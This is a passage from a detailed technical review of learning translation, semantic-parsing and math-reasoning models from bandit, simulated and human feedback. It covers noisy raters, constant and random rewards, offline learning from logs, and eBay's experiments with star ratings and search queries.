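so that g = 5 allows six different ratings and g = 1 only two, good or bad. With six or more possible ratings the systems learned as well as from exact scores. Even with two they gained at least a point of per-sentence BLEU.

The second adds random variation, which the researchers fitted to real data. They used 7,200 translations that several workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had each rated from 0 to 100, and measured how far individual ratings strayed from the average. On that scale, the simulated rating comes from a normal distribution with mean s and variance λσ(s)², where

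σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s < 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise.

People largely agree about terrible and excellent translations and disagree about the rest. For a translation with an average rating of 50, the standard deviation is about 33, so ratings of 20 and 80 are both ordinary. Setting λ to 1 gives the simulated ratings the same variance as human ratings. With that much variance, the systems lost about 30% of their gain in per-sentence BLEU. A fifth of the human variance did no harm. When the variance exceeded the human level, the gains shrank quickly but did not disappear.

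The third distortion makes the rater harsh or generous:

s′ = s^ρ

With ρ = 2, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.09, and with ρ = 0.5 it becomes 0.55. The systems kept at least 90% of their gain at most settings. Only an extremely harsh rater (ρ = 4, which turns 0.3 into 0.008) reduced the gain substantially, by up to 35%.

It makes sense that variation did the most harm, because a noisy rater often puts translations in the wrong order, while a harsh rater preserves the order and a coarse one only adds ties. If two translations deserve 30 and 40, the fitted formula implies that a noisy rater scores the worse one higher nearly two times in five. These errors cancel out over many ratings, so the learner needs more data but still moves in the right direction on average.

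Real raters may also make errors that do not cancel out, such as rewarding fluent English that gets the meaning wrong. In all three distortions, the rating depends only on the BLEU score, so the simulated rater is inconsistent but still tends to favor translations with high BLEU scores. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged a related simplification, since real disagreement probably depends on the sentence as well as the score. Their result makes it plausible that people's inconsistency would not prevent learning, but a simulation could not test whether people's preferences would lead to better translations than BLEU does.

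### What defeated the entrants in 2017

The competition that the Heidelberg group ran with Amazon was part of WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes the service on Amazon's servers that sent teams the sentences and scores. Teams could first tune their systems on 40,000 sentences, which they could go through more than once. The real run had 1,297,974 sentences, and teams had one attempt at each.

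Averaged over a run of that length, even the winning total is a sentence-level BLEU of just 19 on the 0-to-100 scale. Copying the German text unchanged would have scored 5. The system that had won WMT's news translation task the year before averaged only 11, so translating product descriptions was a different problem from translating news.

Much of the difficulty came from the references. Many were machine translations that editors had corrected for Amazon's website and rewritten to suit customers. A German phrase meaning "burn time: at least 40 hours" had the reference "40 hour minimum burn time", so a good literal translation would have scored badly. For about half of the data, editors had instead worked on the German, and the organisers used the English source as the reference, mistakes included. One such reference reads "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". The organisers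 kept these mistakes on purpose, to imitate the noise in commercial data.

Product names and rare words also made the task harder. About 6% of the German words did not occur in the permitted training data, even after the organisers had removed many lines full of numbers. A system cannot easily find the English translation of an unknown word by sampling, because it assigns the right answer almost no probability. The system trained on the hidden references averaged 60, so the domain could be learned fairly well from full translations.

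The entrants tried several ways around this. Heidelberg's neural systems gradually reduced their exploration to lose fewer points. Maryland relied mainly on its choice of training data. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017) reports that the best model used only a third of the available text. When the team then applied reinforcement learning, the model first got worse because of exploration, then improved only gradually.

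The entry from LIMSI, a laboratory near Paris, used linear regression to predict the score a candidate translation would receive (Wisniewski, 2017, *LIMSI Submission for WMT'17 Shared Task on Bandit Learning*). A bandit algorithm then chose for each sentence whether to use the system adapted with these predictions or the original one. The regression was in effect a simple reward model, and in that respect the entry was closer to later practice, though it learned from simulated scores. LIMSI's system is not on the published list of final totals, which covers only systems that completed the run.

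The organisers also inserted the same 4,000 test sentences at intervals to see which systems were improving. The best learning systems caught up with the non-learning ones in average sentence-level BLEU, which was the reward, but in the main run they never caught up in corpus-level BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. At times one measure fell while the other rose. Both apply versions of the same formula to the same translations, so if learning from one does not reliably improve the other, it is hard to be confident that it would improve what customers care about.

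### The same gain from a constant reward

In July 2019, two months before OpenAI's paper, Choshen, Fox and colleagues in Jerusalem raised a more fundamental doubt in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad.

| Training | BLEU on the test set |
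|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.31 |
| Then REINFORCE with BLEU as reward | 30.73 |
| Then REINFORCE with a constant reward | 30.72 |

The constant reward contains no information about translation, yet it produced practically the same improvement. Choshen and colleagues proposed the peakiness effect as an explanation, in which training makes the model's already likely outputs even more likely, whatever the reward.

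This is consistent with the mathematics of REINFORCE, in which a constant reward gives an average update of zero, because individual updates can still change the model. Suppose a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we apply one update with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1. If the model samples the first candidate, that candidate's probability rises to 0.68. If it samples the second, that one rises to 0.56, and if the third, to 0.46. The changes to the underlying scores average zero, but the highest probability given to any candidate rises from 0.50 to an average of 0.60. An update therefore tends to concentrate probability on one candidate, most often the one that was already most likely.

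Choshen and colleagues measured the effect in a simplified model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, using starting probabilities from a real translation system. They gave a reward of 2 to one token designated as correct, 1 to the other tokens that started in the top ten, and 0 to the rest. If the correct token started in second place, training moved it to first. If it started third or fourth, 100,000 updates were not enough to do so, and if it started lower, its probability barely changed even after a million. In the real system, about half of the correct words that were not already in first place ranked fourth or lower. These results suggest that REINFORCE would fix only near misses, which simple re-ranking might fix with less computation.

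They had another reason to suspect that the reward had little effect. Subtracting a baseline, so that the rewards averaged zero, should have helped learning. It did in the simplified model, but it stopped the translation system from learning at all. This is what one would expect if the improvement came from rewards being positive, and it is the opposite of what the Heidelberg group saw in 2017.

This objection applies with some force to the Maryland results. Per-sentence BLEU was measured on sampled translations. A more confident model samples fewer odd words, so its score can rise even if its preferred translations stay the same. The researchers also started with a poorly trained German system, whose samples would have been erratic, and its per-sentence BLEU rose by 7.07 points but its held-out BLEU by only 1.61. In the held-out test, the system chose the most probable word at each step,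 so extra confidence alone would not have raised the score. Some of the held-out improvement is therefore probably real learning, but the experiments had no constant-reward control to show how much.

### The reply from Heidelberg

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued that Choshen and colleagues had tested reinforcement learning where there was little left to learn, since they had drawn its sentences from the same collection they had used for supervised training. Researchers had always justified bandit feedback as a way to adapt a system to a new kind of text.

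Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore compared two German–English systems, one already trained on TED talks and the other on the general WMT data. Both then learned from simulated BLEU rewards on TED talks. The results include minimum risk training (MRT), a related method that compares several sampled translations of the same sentence, here five.

| Training on TED talks | System already trained on TED | System trained on other text |
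|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT | 34.68 | 27.08 |

When the models had nothing new to learn, no method gained much more than half a point. On unfamiliar text, training with an informative reward gained up to 4.5 points with one sample per sentence and 6.7 with MRT, while training with a constant reward gained nothing. The constant reward also increased the model's confidence in its top choice more than any other method. If greater confidence caused the gains, the model trained with the constant reward should have improved the most.

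The baseline again helped, by nearly two points, because it let the system learn to avoid bad translations. MRT benefits from the same effect, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that the usual version does not maximise the average reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct words could move up from low ranks, particularly when the system explored more, but more exploration lowered BLEU on unfamiliar text.

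This is a convincing answer for domain adaptation, which covers most of the Heidelberg experiments. Kreutzer had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the constant-reward control is simple and the difference is large. The answer does not fully explain the Jerusalem result. With a constant reward on familiar text, Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41 points and Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained 0.01, so the two groups' results differ even where their settings are most alike. Differences in the systems and learning rates may be responsible. The reward was again BLEU against hidden references, so the reply shows that the algorithm responds to the reward it is given, which is useful to know before collecting rewards from people.

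### Random rewards in language models

The issue returned in 2025 with language models that learn mathematics from automatically checked answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the Jerusalem paper among earlier hints that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly bad rewards. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.) Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

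| The model receives a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the majority of its own earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, decided by a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training Qwen with rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Random rewards did not work on most other models, and Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse. On a competition test written after the models were trained, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen.

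The bad rewards mostly changed the model's style. Before training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and these answers were right far more often than the others. Random rewards increased the share to over 90%. Starting each answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. This is similar to the peakiness effect, except that the model became more likely to use a whole method of solving problems. The gain was also about fifty times larger than in the Jerusalem experiment, though it was measured in percentage points of accuracy instead of BLEU.

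Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1 but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002, which favours tokens the model was already likely to produce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and that runs without it often improved while runs with it sometimes declined. They also obtained gains from random rewards in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a model whose answers are mostly right. That would explain why random rewards don't badly harm strong models, but it doesn't explain very well why those models improve.

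Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that when contaminated models are trained on spurious rewards, the answers become more predictable to them while the questions become less predictable, which suggests that they are recalling the answers.

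Contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised data had begun. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs with the earlier version's answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. With the later version's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since the data and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

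The paper emphasizes its best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80%, but these deserve some suspicion. Random rewards push each run in a different direction, and choosing the best of 16 by test score brings back the information about correctness that the rewards left out. The average gains are a fairer guide, and they are still above zero.

The newer results also affect how to read tests with noisy raters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced up to 70% of the correct answers in training with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science, whereas Llama got worse once half of the labels were wrong. Qwen's apparent robustness may only mean that its gains depended little on the reward, since a model that improves with random rewards will also appear robust to noise. The Maryland systems' tolerance of noisy ratings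 is open to the same reading, although the 30% loss at human-level variance suggests that the ratings mattered. A control with uninformative rewards would have helped to show whether the systems were robust to noise or depended little on the ratings. The Heidelberg group included such a control, with randomised ratings, when it tested real customer feedback at eBay.

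## Learning offline from logged outputs and scores

The online algorithms of 2015 to 2017 do two things that a company with real customers would rather avoid. They sample translations, so some customers receive one that the system itself considers second-best, and they change the system after every score, before anyone can check the result. Commercial systems usually show the most probable output, store it in a log with the customer's reaction, and leave any training for later. Learning from such a log is called offline learning. (The MIT chatbots also learned offline, but through a different method, Q-learning.)

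Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explain that live updates are too risky because some users give malicious or unrepresentative feedback, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and because an algorithm can attribute a bad score to the wrong word. Lawrence (2018), in *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP*, notes that a live system can also get worse without anyone noticing. With a log, developers can try several algorithms and settings on the same data, and test the best one before customers see it. But according to Kreutzer and colleagues, companies mostly used their logs only to assess the current system and decide whether to keep it.

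### Why the standard correction fails

A log is a biased sample, because it contains only what the old system chose to show. The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring. It estimates the average reward that a new policy π would earn from a log of n outputs by the old policy μ:

V(π) = (1/n) Σₜ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / μ(yₜ | xₜ)

Here yₜ is the logged output for input xₜ, and rₜ is its reward. The denominator, called the propensity, is the probability that the old system chose that output. Suppose the old system showed translation A 80 times in 100 and translation B 20 times, and the new system would show each half of the time. The formula multiplies A's rewards by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each translation counts as if customers had seen it 50 times. PPO and GRPO use the same ratio to learn from recent samples, which works because they sample their outputs at random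 and record the probabilities.

In deterministic logging, a system always shows its most probable translation. Every logged translation then has a propensity of 1, so dividing by the propensity corrects nothing, and no weighting can recover ratings of translations that nobody saw. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) cite theoretical work from 2008 showing that learning from a log is impossible unless the system that produced it explored enough. They tested whether it could still work for translation.

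### An objective that favours everything in the log

With every propensity equal to 1, the formula becomes

V(π) = (1/n) Σₜ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ)

Lawrence and colleagues called this deterministic propensity matching. Training raises V by making the logged translations more probable, in proportion to their rewards. As in REINFORCE without a baseline, even bad translations become more probable if their rewards are slightly above zero. But the log contains only one translation of each sentence, so there is no better translation to offset this increase.

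The table uses a log of two sentences whose translations earned rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. These rewards come from a toy example in Lawrence's thesis. For four possible new systems, the table gives the value of the objective and of a reweighted version of it.

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
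| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.90 |

The plain objective is highest for the system that repeats both translations with certainty. If the system stops producing the bad one, the objective falls from 0.60 to 0.45, even though almost any other translation of that sentence might be better. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this problem arises with any log with positive rewards. The proof also covers inverse propensity scoring, so random sampling would not have solved the problem. Using losses instead of rewards reverses it, and the system can then do best by avoiding everything in the log.

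The first remedy is to divide by the total probability that the new system gives to the logged outputs:

V(π) = Σₜ rₜ · π(yₜ | xₜ) / Σₜ π(yₜ | xₜ)

This is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so raising all the probabilities together no longer helps. Differentiating it gives each logged output an update proportional to rₜ − V. In the first row of the table, V is 0.60, so the good translation gets a factor of +0.3 and the bad one −0.3. Reweighting therefore works much like the reward baseline in REINFORCE, with V as the baseline.

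The reweighted objective has its own flaw, as the last row shows. It reaches its maximum of 0.90 even if the new system gives the good translation almost no probability, as long as it gives the bad one none. In a larger log, reaching the maximum requires giving no probability to any translation except those with the highest reward, which rules out many that are nearly as good. The objective also doesn't account for where the freed probability goes, so the system may replace a mediocre translation with a much worse one. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training when results on held-out data get worse.

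### Adding a reward model

The second remedy, doubly controlled estimation, adds a reward model r̂ that can score translations outside the log:

V(π) = (1/n) Σₜ [ (rₜ − c · r̂(xₜ, yₜ)) · π̄(yₜ | xₜ) + c · Σ_y r̂(xₜ, y) · π(y | xₜ) ]

Here π̄ is the new system's probability for the logged output divided by the average of these probabilities over the log. In the basic version, c is 1. The sum over y is the average predicted reward of all the outputs the new system might produce for that sentence. The first part corrects the prediction where the log contains a real reward.

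Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8 for the good translation in the toy log and 0.4 for the bad one. The second sentence also has two unrated translations, with predicted rewards of 0.7 and 0.1. A new system keeps the good translation with certainty and replaces the bad one with one of these. The values of π̄ are then 2 and 0, so the correction is (0.1 × 2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. With the better replacement, the predicted part is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75 and the total is 0.85. With the worse one, the predicted part is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45 and the total is 0.55. Keeping both logged translations gives 0.60, so the objective now rises with the good replacement and falls with the bad one. The reweighted objective would be 0.90 for either replacement.

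RLHF maximises the part with the predicted rewards, minus a KL penalty. By 2017 the Heidelberg group was already training a translation system partly on a learned model's scores for outputs that nobody had rated, although the rewards behind that model were simulated. In 2020, after OpenAI had published its method, Kreutzer and colleagues called it promising to learn a reward model from human feedback and then use it to supply unlimited feedback. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much bias this might introduce.

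The 2017 reward model was a random forest that averaged the predictions of ten decision trees. It predicted a translation's BLEU score from the translation system's own features. On individual translations it was wrong by about 15 points for TED talks and 11 for news, but its average prediction was within a point of the true average. A refined version of the method sets c to the covariance of the real and predicted rewards divided by the variance of the predicted rewards, the value that reduces noise the most.

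### What the translation experiments found

Lawrence and colleagues adapted a German–English statistical system to TED talks (122,000 training sentences) and a French–English one to news commentary (30,000). For each task they made one log of the system's most probable translations and another of randomly sampled translations, for which they could use the true propensities. The rewards were again simulated with sentence-level BLEU. The table gives the improvement in BLEU on the test set, including some figures from Lawrence's thesis.

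| Method | TED, most probable | TED, sampled | News, most probable | News, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.94 | +0.81 |
| Reward model, c = 1 | +1.41 | +2.04 | +1.05 | +1.18 |
| Reward model, calculated c | +2.02 | +2.09 | +1.13 | +0.95 |
| Tuning on references | +2.82 | +2.82 | +2.81 | +2.81 |

The best method for deterministic logs achieved about 70% of the possible gain on TED talks and 40% on news. Adding the reward model helped more than reweighting alone in every case, even though the model made large errors on individual sentences. Lawrence also tried treating the 2,000 best-rated logged translations as references, which gained half a point on news and nothing on TED talks.

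The sampled logs were hardly better than the deterministic ones. Lawrence and colleagues attribute this to what they call implicit exploration. A deterministic system never tries a second translation of the same sentence, but it translates the same word or phrase differently in different sentences, depending on the surrounding words. The log therefore contains scores for several translations of the same word or phrase. Adverts don't have parts that recur in this way.

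This explanation is plausible, but these systems needed very little exploration because they had only 12 to 14 feature weights to adjust, and nearly every logged sentence provided evidence about all of them. Neural systems have millions of weights and can learn to treat each sentence differently, so the result may not apply to them.

The researchers also tested whether a company could use a log to predict how good a new system would be without trying it on customers. They used 10,000 sampled translations because the bias in a deterministic log can't be corrected. The best estimate for news was about 1 BLEU point too high, but the same method was 6 points too high on TED talks, and plain reweighting was 8 points too low on news. The old and new systems differed by only about 3 points, so the larger errors could easily lead a company to choose the wrong one.

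The group then applied these methods to neural translation and eBay customers' star ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018). They call the reweighted version deterministic propensity matching.

### Judging database queries without being able to read them

The first test of learning from human feedback outside translation was on semantic parsing, which turns a question into a query that a computer can run. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) used questions about OpenStreetMap, a map database that volunteers maintain. Few people can write queries for it, and checking the answers is also hard. For example, a user who asks how many hotels there are in Paris can't tell whether the database's answer, 951, is right.

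The researchers therefore had a program turn each query into a short form for the user to check. For the hotel question, the form would list the town as Paris, the thing to look for as "tourism: hotel" and the type of question as "how many". The user marks each line yes or no, depending on whether it matches the question, and can hover over a tag to see its description from the OpenStreetMap wiki. There are eight types of line, including distance and compass direction. For a question about towns north of Heidelberg, one query produced a line that said "South", a mistake anyone can spot.

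Nine people filled in forms for 995 queries, one person per query, as would happen with real users. They averaged 16.4 seconds per form, or about four and a half hours in all, and finished most forms in under 10 seconds. They approved every line for 531 of the queries.

Unlike a single score, these answers show which part of a query is wrong. A script traces each line back to the tokens that produced it and gives those tokens a reward of 1 or 0. Training then maximises

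(1/n) Σₜ Σⱼ rₜⱼ · log π(yₜⱼ | yₜ,₍<ⱼ₎, xₜ)

where yₜⱼ is the j-th token of query t and rₜⱼ is its reward. Since the rewards are only 1 or 0, this amounts to ordinary supervised training on the tokens that people approved, while ignoring the rest. The parser can thus learn from the correct parts of a faulty query.

Reweighting was harder to transfer to a neural network. It requires the new system's probability for every output in the log, but the network trained on batches of 80, and recomputing all the probabilities after each batch would have added about 5.5 hours to every pass through the data. Lawrence and Riezler instead computed the total of these probabilities with slightly older weights and refreshed it four times per pass, a method they called one-step-late reweighting. They acknowledged that this loses the formal justification. It also loses the baseline effect, because the total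 is now a constant in each update, so it changes the size of the step but no longer lowers the probability of outputs with below-average rewards. That matters less here because outputs with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the update.

The parser started from 2,000 questions with correct queries and had an F1 score of 57.45. F1 combines how often the parser answers and how often its answers are right. The researchers also simulated feedback on a larger log of 22,765 queries by comparing each one with the correct query.

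| Training | 995 queries, human feedback | 22,765 queries, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fully approved queries treated as correct | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| One score per query | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| One score per query, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Scores for tokens | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Scores for tokens, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The one-point gain is small but encouraging, since it came from an afternoon's work by people who could not read the queries. It was statistically significant compared with both the original parser and training on the fully approved queries. The improvement from reweighting the token scores was not significant in either column. Most of the questions that the best parser newly answered correctly involved a corrected tag. For example, when asked for the closest florist, the old parser searched for land used for retail, while the new one searched for florists.

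The table doesn't show how much human error hurt the results, because the simulated log was 23 times larger and there was no simulated log of 995 queries for comparison. People may have been somewhat lenient. They approved 53% of their queries in full, while only 46% of the larger log matched the correct query exactly, although a query can differ from the reference and still be right. The simulated feedback also compared tokens position by position, so a single missing token would make most of the later ones count as wrong.

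Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, suggested building such forms into virtual assistants. A user who asked about hotels would then notice if the assistant had counted restaurants, so filling in the form would help the user as well as the developer. If the user rejected a line, the assistant could offer its next most probable query without that line.

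Correct answers, where they exist, are much more useful than ratings. In her thesis, Lawrence trained the same initial parser on questions with known answers, so it could try several queries per question and check which ones returned the correct answer. Its F1 score rose by more than 12 points, compared with 7 points for the best result from simulated feedback on one logged query per question.

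## The eBay test with real customers' ratings and clicks

Unlike the nine people who checked database queries for researchers, some customers of the online marketplace eBay rated translations of product titles while they were shopping. In 2018 Kreutzer, then an intern at eBay, and colleagues trained a neural translation system on the company's log of these ratings and on a second log of customers' searches and clicks. They describe the work as the first real-world attempt to improve neural translation with human feedback.

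### What the stars measured

The ratings came from eBay's Spanish site, which showed machine translations of English titles. When customers moved the mouse over a title, they saw the English original and five stars. The site invited them to rate the translation but didn't explain what each number of stars meant. The log holds about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings of the others. Customers rated generously, and 40,064 titles (58%) had the full five stars.

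To check the ratings, the researchers asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the same translations. The experts did get instructions, which said that a translation needed all the information in the original to earn four stars and had to be fluent as well to earn five. They still barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This slightly understates their agreement, because the measure counts a four against a five as a full disagreement. Their average ratings also had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Ratings as inconsistent as the experts' can't correlate well with anything, so this doesn't prove the customers wrong.

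Annotators were more consistent on an easier task, in which three of them only had to agree or disagree with each of 2,000 customer ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and the majority agreed with 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The researchers had balanced the sample, so it contained a larger share of low ratings than the log did, and the annotators would probably have accepted more than 42% of the whole log. But this wouldn't make the stars much more useful, because if most translations are decent and most customers give five stars, the ratings will often match the quality of the translations by coincidence.

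One disputed title, for bean seeds, lists the varieties Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and merged the last two varieties into a purple and green "Top Crop King". Customers gave the translation one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average, and the annotators who checked the customers' rating called the rating incorrect. One star seems severe, but the translation should have lost marks under the experts' instructions for distorting information.

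Kreutzer and colleagues give several reasons why star ratings might not reflect the quality of the translation. Customers may be reacting to the picture, the product or the whole transaction, and some may give false ratings on purpose. Most product titles are strings of keywords, so it is hard to say what a good translation would look like. A low rating also doesn't show whether the Spanish is clumsy or wrong.

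### Real stars against shuffled stars

The researchers started with a system trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from parliamentary proceedings, film subtitles and other public text, but no product titles. The logged translations came from a different system, the one eBay used on its site. The researchers first applied the offline objectives from the group's earlier work. They then tried the much simpler method of treating the logged translations as references and training their system to imitate them.

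| Training | Use of the stars | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.38 |
| Reweighted offline objective | Real stars | 28.19 |
| Reweighted offline objective | Shuffled stars | 28.19 |
| Offline objective with reward model | Real stars | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all logged titles | None | 34.47 |
| Imitation of five-star titles | As a filter | 34.35 |
| Imitation of a random sample of the same size | None | 34.16 |

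For the third row, the researchers shuffled the stars among the titles, which destroyed any connection between a translation and its rating. The result was the same to two decimal places, so learning from these customers' stars was no better than learning from randomly assigned ones.

Training with a reward model raised the estimated ratings without improving the translations, a failure that later became familiar. The reward model was a small neural network that learned to predict the stars, and on held-out titles its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the real ratings. The same design reached 0.88 when predicting simulated BLEU scores. By the reward model's estimate, training raised the average customer rating by about 1.5 points from 53.9. BLEU did not change, and the translation edit rate, which counts the corrections needed to match a reference, got worse, rising from 57.6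 to 64.3. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

#### Why imitation worked

Imitation raised the score by about six points whether or not the researchers used the stars to choose the titles. The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant, though using all the titles gave the highest score. The system improved because it saw product titles at all. Before training, for example, it translated a set of makeup brushes as "galletas de maquillaje", or makeup biscuits, while eBay's system had used the correct "pinceles para maquillaje". A system can learn thousands of such terms by copying eBay's translations. Kreutzer and colleagues compare the effect to back-translation, a standard technique in which a system trains on machine-made translations.

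Imitating the logged translations alone reached 31.98. The rest of the gain came from adding minimum risk training, with closeness to the logged translation as the reward. The same method with human reference translations of 62,162 titles also gained about six points, so eBay's machine translations were nearly as good to learn from as human ones. That is useful for anyone building a new system, but eBay already had the system that produced the translations. The log could help eBay improve on that system only if it contained information about which translations were good, and the star ratings added none that the learner could use.

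The same logged titles produced no gain under the offline objectives because those objectives used the average rating as a baseline. Imitation makes every logged title more probable, whereas with the baseline, the updates that make logged titles more probable roughly cancel out those that make them less probable. This removes the benefit of copying and leaves mainly the effect of the stars, so comparing with shuffled stars is a good test of that effect.

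To check that the algorithm could learn from better ratings, the researchers also simulated a log of product titles, with sentence-level BLEU in place of the star ratings. The reweighted objective now raised BLEU from 28.38 to 30.19, and shuffling the scores lowered it to 28.20. With a reward model, BLEU reached 31.11, close to the 31.78 of a system that learned online. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the group's follow-up study with recruited raters, concludes from this that unreliable ratings caused the failure at eBay.

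That is probably right, but noise may not be the only problem. BLEU scores vary widely, while more than half of the titles had the maximum number of stars. Even perfectly consistent ratings would have taught the system little if nearly all of them were five stars. A simulation with equally generous scores could have separated the two problems.

### A reward made from search queries

The second log came from customers who searched in Spanish for products with English listings. Each example arose in four steps.

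1. A customer typed a query, such as "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock).
2. eBay translated the query into English and searched its listings.
3. It translated the titles of the matching products into Spanish and showed them.
4. The customer clicked on one, and eBay stored the query, its translation, the English title and the Spanish title.

The researchers then measured how many of the customer's own words appeared in the title. In this example the title contained "bicicleta", but "lock" had been translated as "cerradura", a word for a door lock. One of the two query words appeared, so the recall was 0.5. (The printed formula divides by the length of the title, but the worked example divides by the length of the query.) The researchers discarded searches where the query was the same in both languages or where over 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This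 left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original log.

Recall can be computed for any translation, even one that no customer has seen, so the system could sample five translations of each title and receive a reward for every word that matched the query. To allow for spelling mistakes, a word of up to ten letters counted as a match if it was within two edits of a query word, so "ropa" (clothes) would earn a reward when the customer had typed "rojo" (red).

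The researchers combined this reward with imitation of the logged titles, because the reward alone would have taught the system to output only the words of the query. Imitation served a similar purpose to the KL penalty in RLHF.

| System | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Imitation of logged titles | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Imitation plus reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.12 |

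Query recall rose by 22 points, but imitation alone accounts for 17 of them and for nearly all of the improvement in BLEU. The reward added 5 points of recall and 0.13 of BLEU, a difference that the researchers report as statistically significant. More impressively, the reward raised recall above the 65.33 of the titles logged from eBay's own system, which imitation alone had not done. The new system therefore used more of the customers' vocabulary than the system it was copying.

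Training on the reward taught the system to call a drill "taladro" instead of "perforadora", and a drill attachment "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. In one title, it learned to call makeup brushes "brochas", as customers did, but translated foundation, the cosmetic, as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. In a title for men's and women's shoe boxes, it inserted the word "para" (for), which the customer had typed, and left out any mention of women.

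#### How much of this was human feedback?

Kreutzer and colleagues present the result as learning from human feedback without human reference translations. That is accurate in that the queries came from people, but the clicks only determine which titles enter the data. A customer may click because of the price or the picture, and the reward would be the same whatever the reason. The experiment also has no control for the clicks, such as titles that customers saw and ignored, so it can't show whether clicks are related to translation quality.

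The useful information is in the query, which contains the customer's own Spanish words for the product and so is closer to a fragment of a reference translation than to a rating. The researchers assumed that a good title repeats the query and chose the rules for matching words, so they largely designed the reward themselves, using human data. The design makes sense for a search engine, where customers need to recognise what they are looking for. But it would not work for tasks in which users don't supply part of the answer in advance, and its success is little evidence of whether a system can learn from people's opinions of its output.

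### Marking the parts that are right

In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, all at eBay, proposed asking users to highlight a correct part of the translation instead of choosing a number of stars. Khadivi and Matusov had also worked on the star ratings. The three expected highlighting to be easier and less subjective. Training then works as it did with the token rewards for database queries, with the system learning only from the marked words.

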